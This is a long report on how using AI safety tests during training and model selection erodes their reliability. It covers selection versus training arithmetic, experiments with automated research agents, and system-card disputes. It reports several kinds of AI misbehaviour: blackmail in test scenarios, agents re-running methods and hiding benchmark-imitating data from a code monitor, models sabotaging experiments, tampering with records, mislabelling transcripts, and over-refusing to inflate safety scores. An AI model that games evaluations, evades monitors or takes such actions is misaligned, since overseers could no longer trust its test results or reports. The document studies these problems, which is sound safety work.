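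For the ImageNet result to apply to a safety test, the test would need thousands of independent items drawn from a source that developers can sample again. Developers would have to see only total scores, or at least keep what they learn from transcripts out of the training data. The differences between variants would have to be larger than the noise. Developers could claim only that one variant is safer than another, or that the failure rate is below a threshold where an error of one or two percentage points wouldn't matter. A comparison of two training methods on 2,000 varied prompts, with nobody reading the failures, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. A claim of 0% blackmail based on a handful of honeypots that the team also used to choose its training data meets almost none of them.

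## Is selecting models by a safety test as harmful as training on it?

A developer can use a safety test to discard models that fail it, or to train models to pass it. Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that these two uses damage the test to very different degrees. He was writing about tests for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later post about which signs of good behaviour belong in training, restates his argument.

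### Discarding failures or training them away

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, and 10% of them produce an aligned model. A safety test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to get around, because for every misaligned model that fails, there is another misaligned model with almost the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that passes.

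If the developer keeps the test out of training and discards finished models that fail it, 100 ideas will produce 10 aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developer needs between five and six attempts to get a model that passes.

Now suppose the developer changes the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, to include a penalty for failing the test. A small change in weights is enough to make the 81 failing misaligned models pass, and that change need not make them aligned. If all 100 models learn to pass, passing doesn't help distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, and a model that passes still has only the original 10% chance of being aligned.

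MacDermott thinks the answer is probably 10% but doesn't claim to prove it, because the set-up doesn't determine how the penalty changes the course of training. Training on the test would have to make about 40 of those 81 models genuinely aligned to match the 50% from discarding failures.

He compares the two approaches to two ways of looking for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one. Someone who puts up a poster offering a million pounds for a translation of that sentence will probably get a person who has just looked it up.

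### Why retrying preserves the odds

Statisticians call the discarding method rejection sampling. Let q be the probability that a random idea produces a model that passes. To return a particular passing model m on attempt j, the search must fail j − 1 times and then draw m. Adding up all the possible attempts gives:

P(search returns m) = P(m) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = P(m)/q = P(m | pass)

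Retrying affects how long the developer waits but not what kind of model comes out. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that this model is aligned:

odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned)/P(pass | misaligned)

In MacDermott's example the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio of pass rates is 9, so the final odds are even.

This is consistent with the earlier case of 50 equally unsafe variants, one of which could easily pass by luck. None of those variants was safer than the others, so even a pass on the first attempt couldn't have identified a safer one. MacDermott's 50% needs no correction for the number of attempts because he assumes the developer knows that 10% of the ideas work.

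Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, starts from one set of weights and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss, rather than drawing models at random. If the loss includes a penalty for failing the safety test, gradient descent will tend to find a passing model near where it started, and in MacDermott's example that model is misaligned.

Neural network theorists have not settled whether training nonetheless behaves like random sampling. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes an alternative called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until the training loss falls below a threshold. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) compared how often variants of gradient descent and an approximation of random sampling arrived at the same solutions. The paper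 called the similar results promising evidence that the two methods behave alike. If that held for large language models, adding a test to the loss would act much like discarding models that fail it, and MacDermott's contrast would mostly disappear.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strong version of this idea "likely false" for real networks. One training method does sample correctly in principle, but only over unrealistically long runs. Ordinary gradient descent also departs from random sampling on small scales, which may be the scales that matter here because MacDermott's worry is about neighbours with nearly identical weights. Safety training also usually starts from a single model that has already learned a great deal, which makes it even less like drawing a new network at random.

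### Taking the first pass or the top score

Selecting by a safety test can only choose among models that training has already produced. If one candidate in 10,000 passes by recognising the test, the chance that a set of 50 candidates includes one of these is at most 50/10,000, or 0.5%. Training on the test has no comparable limit, because gradient descent can make a behaviour common even if it was almost absent at the start.

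That protection weakens as the search gets longer, especially if the developer keeps the highest scorer instead of the first model to pass. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an artificial example with five possible answers, two of which score far better than they deserve:

| Answer | Share of draws | Test score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
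| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single draw has an average true quality of 0.31. Picking the top scorer of eight draws raises the average to 0.68. With 50 draws the average falls to 0.40, and with thousands it approaches 0.10 because the search almost always finds answer e.

Taking the first answer that scores at least 0.80 would give an average quality of 0.79, no matter how many draws it took. But raising the pass mark to 0.90 would cut the average to 0.36, because it excludes the only good answer above 0.50. So a threshold helps only if most of the answers above it are good. Wahi's example is about answers from one model, but the arithmetic is the same for choosing among models.

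*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a formal condition for when selecting the highest-scoring candidate reduces the risk of misalignment. If the probability that a candidate is misaligned falls as its score rises, all the way to the top score, then choosing from more candidates can only reduce the risk. If that probability rises with the score, choosing from more candidates increases the risk. A safety test could meet the first condition over most of its range but fail it near a perfect score, for instance if models that recognise the test outscore well-behaved models that make occasional mistakes.

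There is experimental evidence that selection can go too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, to choose the best of n answers. A second "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. Its score followed the curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the reward directly, produced a similar relationship between the two scores. For a given distance from the original model, it improved and over-optimised the answers more slowly than selection did. So when developers push for the highest possible score, selection and training look more similar than in MacDermott's example.

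### Developers who learn from each failure

MacDermott concedes that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and usually want the highest score they can get, rather than drawing ideas at random until one passes. He still thinks that ordinary model selection involves a lot of random trial, and that overfitting from it has been a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting from training. The ImageNet evidence supports him, at least for large tests where researchers see only total scores.

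A reply on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar distinction. It recommends trying many plausible approaches and keeping those that look better under a detection technique. According to the reply, this should work better than gradient descent against the technique, but the iteration still makes the technique less reliable and "potentially much less likely to work".

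The pseudonymous writer dil-leik-og objects to the distinction between selecting on a test and training on it in the response post *When is it Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?* An alignment proxy is any measurable sign that a model is aligned. Dil-leik-og argues that ordinary training data and objectives already contain many such signs, so no form of training leaves a test unaffected. In a comment to MacDermott, dil-leik-og wrote, "Both approaches modify the distribution of models". Training on a proxy can make passing the test weaker evidence of alignment and still leave the developer better off, if it increases the share of aligned models enough.

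The two effects can balance. Suppose feedback from the test helps a developer find better ideas, so that 30% of new models are aligned instead of 10%. Suppose the developer also learns from it what passes, so that 40% of misaligned models pass instead of 10%. By the odds formula, a passing model then has a 49% chance of being aligned, almost the same as before, and the developer needs about two attempts to produce a passing model instead of between five and six.

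The search would be just as good at producing an aligned model and would use fewer resources. But a pass would be weaker evidence of alignment, raising its probability only from 30% to 49%. A developer who noticed that the ideas had improved but still believed that only 10% of misaligned models pass would estimate the probability at 79%.

dil-leik-og also suggests that training on a proxy early, before a model can fake the behaviour, might instil good values that last as it becomes more capable. The response supports this with a hypothetical training scheme and no experiment. Its argument that the outcome depends on both the share of aligned models and the ratio of pass rates doesn't rely on that suggestion.

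### Weak tests and rare successes

MacDermott's 50% also depends on fairly generous numbers. As he acknowledges, if only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 2%. Even his original test would raise it only to 8%.

He suggests combining several independent tests. Their ratios of pass rates multiply, so two tests as good as his original would raise a 1% chance to 45%. The developer would need about 56 attempts on average to find a model that passed both, which would be hard to afford if each attempt were a full training run. The ratios also multiply only if the tests' errors are independent, and two honeypots written by the same team, with the same idea of what misbehaviour looks like, probably miss some of the same models.

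### When ideas succeed or fail together

Commenters on both sides of the exchange pointed out that training ideas are not independent, because the same researchers often think of them and they may all rest on the same assumption about how models learn. Alignment might also be easy enough for many of the ideas to work, or so hard that almost none do.

Suppose, in an example made up for this report, that there are two equally likely worlds. In the easy world, 50% of ideas produce an aligned model, and in the hard world only 1% do. The developer doesn't know which world they are in, and the test is right 90% of the time in both.

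In the easy world, half of all attempts pass, and a passing model has a 90% chance of being aligned. In the hard world, 10.8% of attempts pass, nearly all of them by mistake, and the chance is 8%. Each failure is therefore evidence that the developer is in the hard world. After nine failures in a row, the easy world is almost ruled out:

| Attempt on which a model first passes | Chance of being in the easy world | Chance that the model is aligned |
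|---|---|---|
| 1st | 82% | 75% |
| 2nd | 72% | 67% |
| 3rd | 59% | 57% |
| 5th | 31% | 34% |
| 10th | 2% | 10% |

A model that passes on the tenth attempt has the same test result as one that passes on the first, but the nine earlier failures are evidence about what share of the ideas on the list work. This doesn't contradict the proof that retrying preserves the odds, because in that proof the share is fixed and known.

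Someone who learns only that the developer kept trying until a model passed should put the chance of alignment at 49%, the average of 90% and 8%. If they assume the passing model was the first attempt, they will put it at 75%. A developer who publishes a passing score therefore also needs to publish the number of discarded attempts. The exact percentages depend on the invented worlds. A long run of failures could also mean that the test wrongly rejects aligned models, but either way the failures change how strongly a pass indicates alignment.

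### Which uses weaken a test most

Five common ways of using a safety test can be ranked by how much each is likely to weaken it, assuming developers try about equally hard to raise the score in each case. Wahi rejects any universal ranking of selection, prompting and training, because a small change towards a flaw in the scoring can do more harm than a large change away from it. Searching thousands of candidates for the top score could therefore damage a test more than brief training on loosely similar data.

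1. **One final check.** The developer uses the test only as a final test, so the score has only its ordinary sampling error.

2. **Selection by a threshold.** The developer fixes a pass mark in advance, discards models that fail and learns nothing else from them. A pass still separates aligned from misaligned models as well as it did before, but readers need to know how many attempts came first.

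3. **Guided search.** Scores or transcripts influence what the developer tries next. Misaligned models become more likely to pass, by an amount that depends on how much the developer learns from each look and how closely the next attempt targets the failures.

4. **Training on similar data.** No test item enters the training set, but the model practises on cases that resemble the test, as in the honeypot-like scenarios of Kutasov and colleagues. How much the test suffers is a matter of degree. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, it depends on how far the signals used in training and in evaluation miss the same misbehaviour.

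5. **Training on the test itself.** Gradient descent changes the weights directly to produce a pass. The resulting model may be safer, but its score on that test can no longer show whether it is, and the developer needs a different test to find out.

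## What do experiments show when test scores guide safety training?

In a few recent experiments, researchers used safety scores to guide the training of real language models and then tested those models in some other way. The models often improved more on the tests that had guided their training than on tests that hadn't.

A gap like that doesn't prove adaptive overfitting. To isolate it, researchers would have to keep anything resembling the test out of the training data, use the test's results to make a series of choices, and then compare the final model's scores on the old items and on new items of the same kind. None of these experiments does all three. Most compare the old test with a different kind of test, so distribution shift contributes to the gap, and some train on material very similar to the test.

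### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

Kutasov and colleagues ran many of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic pretrained the model on a huge body of text before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the model can't have learned about the scenario from that text.

The team's first honeypot-like dataset cut the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, worked even less well.

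Better reasoning in the example answers made a much bigger difference. The team tried eight sets of extra instructions for the model that wrote the answers. The best set led the assistant in the transcripts to explain its values as well as refuse the bait, and the rate fell to about 3%. A larger dataset then lowered it to about 1%. The team also repeated some of the comparisons with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results.

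The held-out automated audit showed no matching improvement. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider this kind of training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect but does little to reduce it.

Anthropic also used synthetic honeypots to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations very different from its training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways.

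These results are mainly evidence of narrow training. Adaptive overfitting may have widened the gap between the honeypots and the audit, but the team reports no results on new honeypots, so the size of that effect is unknown.

The 3-million-token advice dataset matched the largest honeypot dataset on the honeypots and gave the best overall score on an older audit. But the problem that the honeypots had revealed still influenced this dataset, because the team first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests.

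Training on other material unlike the test helped too. One dataset combined fictional stories about well-behaved AIs with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. Training on it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a process that has become standard at Anthropic. Staff look for the cause of a problem, test their explanation, and try solutions until one generalises to a held-out test. They then use that solution in a large training run. This is better than training on near-copies of the test, because success on unfamiliar cases is evidence of transfer. But a team that keeps trying solutions until results on the held-out test improve is using it as a development test.

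### Training against one kind of attack

*The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), found a similar pattern with jailbreaks. The researchers repeatedly trained a model to resist an attacker that was learning at the same time. Within three rounds, the attacks' success rate fell to a level the researchers considered safe. However, models trained against only one of three families of attack still failed at least 10% of the time against the other two.

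This training was also narrow. The attacker was learning too, so the model couldn't succeed just by memorising a fixed list of prompts, and its remaining failures involved unfamiliar kinds of attack. The paper recommends that developers document which attack families they hardened a model against.

### Searching with several benchmarks, or with one

Chen and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of selection from the effect of training on similar data, because they banned all benchmark data from training. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores and tried again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in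 total.

For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five development benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't score well by improving only one or two. Agents saw the overall score, the result for each benchmark, and whether the model had passed a check on its general abilities, but no test items.

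The hidden benchmark for each failure tested the same behaviour in a different setting. For example, the agents worked on HarmBench and JailbreakBench for jailbreaks, while StrongREJECT stayed hidden.

For all ten failures, the method with the best development score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect there, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, so at least part of the improvement carried over. But a method could beat the untrained model even if its development score was considerably inflated. Any shortfall on the hidden benchmark could also come from distribution shift, because the settings differ. The hidden benchmark for power seeking was the closest of the ten to a fresh test set, because it was a separate set of games from one of the development benchmarks.

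The results were very different when a search used only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues first tried this with prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. They then gave three teams of eight agents one jailbreak benchmark each:

| Benchmark that guided the search | Share of the gap closed on that benchmark | Result on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen |
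|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | 70.9% | −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap closed |
| HarmBench | 69.3% | Average change of no more than 3 points |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Average change of no more than 3 points |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | Average change of no more than 3 points |

(The prompt-injection figures are for the winning method. For jailbreaks, the middle column is the median of the agents' best results, while the last column is for each team's winner.)

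Luck in selection can't explain most of these gains. The benchmarks in the study average about 200 items. On a test that size, the luckiest of 150 independent scores would close only about a fifth of the gap from a starting score of 50%. Chen and colleagues also retrained the winning prompt-injection method before measuring the 70.9%, so that score didn't come from selecting one lucky training run.

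The agents seem to have found methods that work on one style of prompt, which again suggests narrow training. They did this by keeping what scored well, without any test items in the training data. Testing the methods on new items in the same style would show whether they had also overfitted to the particular prompts in each benchmark.

Models could also score better on a single benchmark by refusing too much. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%. This flaw is in what the benchmark measures, so it would affect even a team that ran the benchmark only once.

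### The hidden benchmark and the audit

The result for all ten failures is based on the method at the top of each leaderboard, so the hidden scores did not affect which method was chosen. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark as a validation set only afterwards, to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Any inflation from that choice is probably small, because they chose from only the top three.

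The researchers did not use the automated audit Petri to make either choice, so it served as the test. For each failure, an auditing model invented new scenarios and held conversations of one, three or five turns with the trained model. A judge then rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length, and the methods also improved larger models.

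For two failures, the team also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, with 100 audits each:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

(Lower audit scores are safer.)

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard were much safer than those at the bottom, but the winning methods were little or no safer than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations. The development benchmarks may not produce any more transfer, the small models may already be about as safe as so little training can make them, or the gains may continue too slowly for this comparison to detect.

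Adaptive overfitting would produce the same pattern. If the top methods scored well partly through luck or by fitting the particular benchmark items, their extra points wouldn't appear in the audit. The data can't show whether this happened, because there are only four methods per failure and the audit differs in kind from the benchmarks. Running the same methods on fresh items from the development benchmarks would help distinguish the explanations. If the winner's lead over the middle method disappeared on those items, adaptive overfitting would be the likely cause; otherwise, the benchmarks and the audit were probably measuring different things.

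Another experiment in the study also suggests that development scores are a poor guide to which of the leading methods is safest. The researchers repeated two searches but allowed only methods that a judge considered novel. For sycophancy, the new winner had a higher development score than the original winner but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the two winners had similar development scores, but the new one was much safer in the audit.

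A test can become less reliable during training even when researchers leave it out of the process. In experiments in 2026, a monitor for misbehaviour lost accuracy in this way.

### The best of 150 scores

Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result is biased upward because it is the best of about 150 scores. The human result is also a best score, but from only about four ideas per failure.

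The bias is probably smaller than it would be for 150 unrelated methods, because agents working on the same failure tended to settle on the same approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Of the 39 methods excluded for cheating, 26 were re-runs of unchanged methods. These re-runs are the purest example of adaptive overfitting in the study, because any increase in their scores was luck. Re-running was also the only kind of cheating that got a method into the top three on its leaderboard.

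In ten cases, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the monitor that checked its code. The agents had not seen test items, but their instructions named the benchmarks, and some agents evidently knew what the benchmarks contained. One planned to describe its data so it wouldn't look like a copy of the categories in IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Building such data is an attempt at narrow training, close to contamination. In eight cases, some of which overlap with the others, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

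These counts include only what the monitoring caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent could also get a similar benefit without breaking the rules by changing one unimportant setting before each new submission.

### Using the audit itself as the target

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The snapshot had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, and its goal was to improve the Petri score across all ten failures.

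In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 training examples and scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which is surprisingly good for so little data. But Petri scores guided the search, so Petri served as a development test. The 65% is the best of more than 50 scores, whereas this search had no influence on the released model's 72%. Running a different audit once on the best solution would show how much of the improvement was specific to Petri. Chen and colleagues caution that they measured only the ten failures they were trying to reduce, so the result doesn't show that the snapshot is nearly as well aligned overall as the released model.

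In similar searches on two open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, twelve agents per model spent a week trying to improve all ten failures at once, with 548 audit conversations for each attempt. The overall score combines how many failures improved with how much of the gap the method closed on them. A score of 20 could mean that all ten improved by about a fifth of the possible amount.

Without a check on over-refusal, these searches would have selected models that refuse too many harmless requests. On GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6. On Qwen2.5-72B, all 12 attempts that scored higher than the one eventually selected failed the over-refusal check, and some had also become worse at school mathematics.

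*The Three-Axis Audit Problem* found much the same problem with attacks. The researchers varied the proportion of harmless examples in the training data, but no mixture produced a model that passed all three checks: direct safety, over-refusal and resistance to other attack families. For two of the three possible pairs of checks, an audit that used only that pair approved a model that wasn't robust.

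### Side effects that only just pass

Even with such checks, a search can exploit the noise in them. Chen and colleagues rejected a model for over-refusal only if the whole confidence interval for its refusal rating lay above a cut-off. Both winners barely passed. The winning GLM-4-32B model's average rating rose from 1.011 before training to 1.047, and the lower end of its interval was right at the cut-off of 1.024. The rise is tiny on a ten-point scale, but it is what one would expect if refusing more tends to raise the safety score, because the search would then favour models that refuse as much as the check allows, including some that pass by luck.

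Something similar may have happened with general ability in the main experiment. The chosen methods lowered the model's IFEval score for all ten failures, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop passed the check, which could detect only losses of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. But all ten scores would be very unlikely to fall if training had no effect on this ability. Safety training may simply reduce this ability, and a check that misses moderate losses lets the search choose methods that cause them.

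Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can only rule out a collapse. In the earlier blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that the chosen methods preserve general capability. In the later paper, they changed this to "largely preserves" and removed "Reliably" from the title.

### New failures after the blackmail rate reached zero

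According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on Anthropic's blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic used honeypot-like data, which closely resembles the test, only for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so training on such data can't fully explain the perfect scores. But the test had guided the development of the newer training methods. The scenario was also public by the time later models were trained, so they might have encountered descriptions of it.

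In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for misbehaviour other than blackmail by placing models from six companies in simulated workplaces. Some models secretly sabotaged research, helped users cover up fraud, mislabelled data or coached people to disclose confidential information. Some of these models had perfect scores on blackmail tests.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered an experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs in a simulated AI laboratory, though it always told the team. In a simulated company, it tampered with records that could have been evidence against the founder in 8 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues asked it to judge whether another model had followed its instructions, and told it that transcripts labelled as non-compliant would be used to train future models not to behave that way. The transcripts showed models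 refusing to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Opus 4.6 wrongly labelled these refusals as compliance 62% of the time.

Models from other companies also failed, in some scenarios more often than Claude models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the laboratory experiment in 11 of 20 runs, which no Claude model did. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs. So Anthropic's reuse of its own blackmail test isn't needed to explain why models fail in scenarios like these.

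Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them in response to what particular models did, so the failure rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in general. Keeping the scenarios in which models behave badly makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of scenarios, which is the opposite of the bias introduced when a developer chooses the best-scoring model.

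The researchers ran each finished scenario 20 more times per model, so a single unlucky run can't account for the rates, but the choice of scenario still affects them. The laboratory scenario came from repeated attempts with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular, and the transcripts for the labelling experiment involved values that Claude models tend to defend. Small changes in wording also greatly affected the results. Claude Mythos Preview mislabelled 86% of the transcripts under the original definition of compliance and 7% under a stricter one, though under the stricter one it usually declined to give a label.

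Low rates are also uncertain with only 20 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with the company's records, but a model that does so up to 14% of the time could plausibly produce the same result. Lynch and colleagues therefore warn against using their figures to rank models.

These findings show that a model with a perfect score on the blackmail test can still seriously misbehave in other ways. The new scenarios test different behaviour, so they don't show that the score is inaccurate for blackmail. Checking its accuracy would take results from new blackmail scenarios, including those in which every model behaves well.

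## How do AI developers use safety tests during training, and what do their results show?

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks and the tests they ran on it. In May 2025 Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that included, for the first time, a detailed alignment assessment, which looked for deception, hidden goals and similar problems. The card started a public dispute about how much developers can learn from tests they run throughout training.

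### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

Anthropic tested many snapshots of Claude Opus 4 and changed the training in response. Thezvi's blog post *Claude 4 You* quotes the model's system card, which says this testing happened "continuously throughout finetuning". Some early snapshots were far too obedient to harmful system prompts and would, for example, help plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic believes it largely fixed this through "multiple rounds of interventions", one of which restored a training dataset that staff had accidentally left out.

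The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that a developer who works this way is bound to end up with a model that passes, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is aligned. The model could recognise the tests and behave well in order to get released. It could also have learned to behave well only in the situations the tests cover. A third possibility, which is adaptive overfitting in the strict sense, is that the released model is just the first "lucky roll" and its siblings often fail similar tests that nobody used for selection.

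nostalgebraist also pointed out that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers don't share), never tested the released version of Opus 4. Apollo had examined an early snapshot and advised against deploying it, though Anthropic expected that the released model would have done better. nostalgebraist doubted that Opus 4 was deceiving anyone, but thought the system card would have looked much the same if it were, and asked for tests that Anthropic would run only on the final model.

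Several Anthropic staff replied, including one of the card's co-authors, who objected that the assessment relied mostly on searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and much less on fixed sets of prompts. Staff had used such a search to find the model's "excessive agency", a tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative, and never built a test set for it. The co-author first wrote that Anthropic had not tried to reduce this behaviour, then corrected the comment to say that it had done some mitigation, though probably not effectively.

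Anthropic also hadn't trained specifically against blackmail. Staff didn't understand why the model did it, and their only targeted remedy was training data that closely resembled the test, which they considered "an unacceptably narrow patch". (Anthropic later trained two other models on such data.) The co-author's defence is convincing on this point. Opus 4 still had a very high blackmail rate, so Anthropic clearly hadn't kept training it until it passed that test.

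A second co-author said that staff stopped once they were "reasonably confident" that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. They gave less weight to tests that had heavily influenced training, but they did not completely separate these from the others, and they did not deliberately ignore any test until the end. All of Anthropic's tests for Claude 4 had therefore guided training to some degree.

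The same co-author found the early snapshots somewhat reassuring, because if Opus 4 were hiding bad intentions, it would probably have slipped up at some point during development. This evidence is less exposed to selection because it comes from all the snapshots, not just the one Anthropic released. However, an early snapshot did misbehave openly in Apollo's tests. Later snapshots behaved better, but that could be because training removed the tendency or because it removed only the visible signs.

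### Searching for failures instead of using a fixed test

The first co-author conceded that searching for failures only moves the problem "one level up". A developer who keeps training until the best search techniques find no failures has fitted the model to those techniques.

Suppose a model has 20 kinds of misbehaviour and an automated auditor can find 15 of them. If the developer fixes each kind the auditor finds, the audit will eventually find nothing, even though five kinds remain. A fixed set of prompts that covers only eight kinds would stop finding problems sooner, with 12 left. The auditor's search is therefore better, and the co-author was right that overfitting sets in later with it. But in both cases the test finds nothing partly because of the repairs and partly because of its own limits, and running the same auditor again won't reveal the remaining five kinds.

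The co-author also doubted that Anthropic had iterated very hard against the assessment for this release. An auditor's results are still fairly informative when it has guided only a few repairs.

### When test results become part of a safety case

Anthropic's staff stressed that the assessment was not a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to the first co-author, a safety case for Opus 4 would rest mainly on the model being too limited to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This is a reasonable defence of the release, but it doesn't make the alignment tests any more informative, and it will no longer hold once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The co-author agreed that Anthropic's methods wouldn't catch every alignment problem in a future model that could fake good behaviour.

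Anthropic (2025) soon attempted a fuller argument in a pilot report on the risk from its models as of early summer 2025. It sent the report to METR, an independent evaluator, and to an internal stress-testing team. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes the work as a six-month analysis that covered nine routes to catastrophic harm and needed information from hundreds of people. The analysis found that the usual approach of combining arguments about capability, alignment and control was inadequate for current models.

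Reviewers of Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 judged several of its supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. They were more confident in their own conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use is a kind of final test, since nobody can tune a model on it before release. But it comes too late to inform the release decision, and a few weeks is too short to learn much about rare failures.

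### Test results in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card

A year after Claude 4, Anthropic was using many more checks. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, these included about 2,600 automated audit sessions, a review of transcripts from training, monitoring of trial deployments, and outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs. The system card gives several examples of how Anthropic responds to bad results.

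In one case, Anthropic removed some training in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, which it had found to contribute to misbehaviour in Opus 4.7. Earlier Claude models had behaved badly in Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which a model manages a simulated retail business, but Opus 4.8 didn't. Anthropic credits the change in training for this improvement. Opus 4.8 was also less successful at business.

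Removing a cause of bad behaviour is less likely to produce overfitting than adding examples that resemble the test, because the change isn't tailored to particular test items. But if the earlier Vending-Bench results helped prompt the change, Opus 4.8's good result on that test is partly a development score. Even if a developer runs a test only once on each model, it becomes a development test when the results from one generation shape the training of the next.

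Anthropic responded differently to problems in conversations about mental health. Opus 4.8 sometimes suggested replacing one method of self-harm with another that it presented as safer, mostly when used through the programming interface with no system prompt. Anthropic strengthened the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, which reduced the problem there. The model itself stayed the same, so the improvement is not evidence about products that other companies build on it.

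Anthropic also released Opus 4.8 with some safety results that were worse than those of Opus 4.7. When an attacker could make up to 200 attempts to hijack the model while it was operating a computer, the attack succeeded 57% of the time even with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. Whatever Anthropic's stopping rule was, it didn't require every safety score to improve. Selection on a test tends to inflate its score, so a bad published score is relatively trustworthy.

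The good scores are harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to misreport flawed results in one honesty test. It also failed to mention problems in its summaries of coding work 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. A difference this large probably reflects real improvement on such tasks. But a reader would also need to know how many independent cases the test contained, and how often its results had guided training, to judge whether a rate of 0% is believable.

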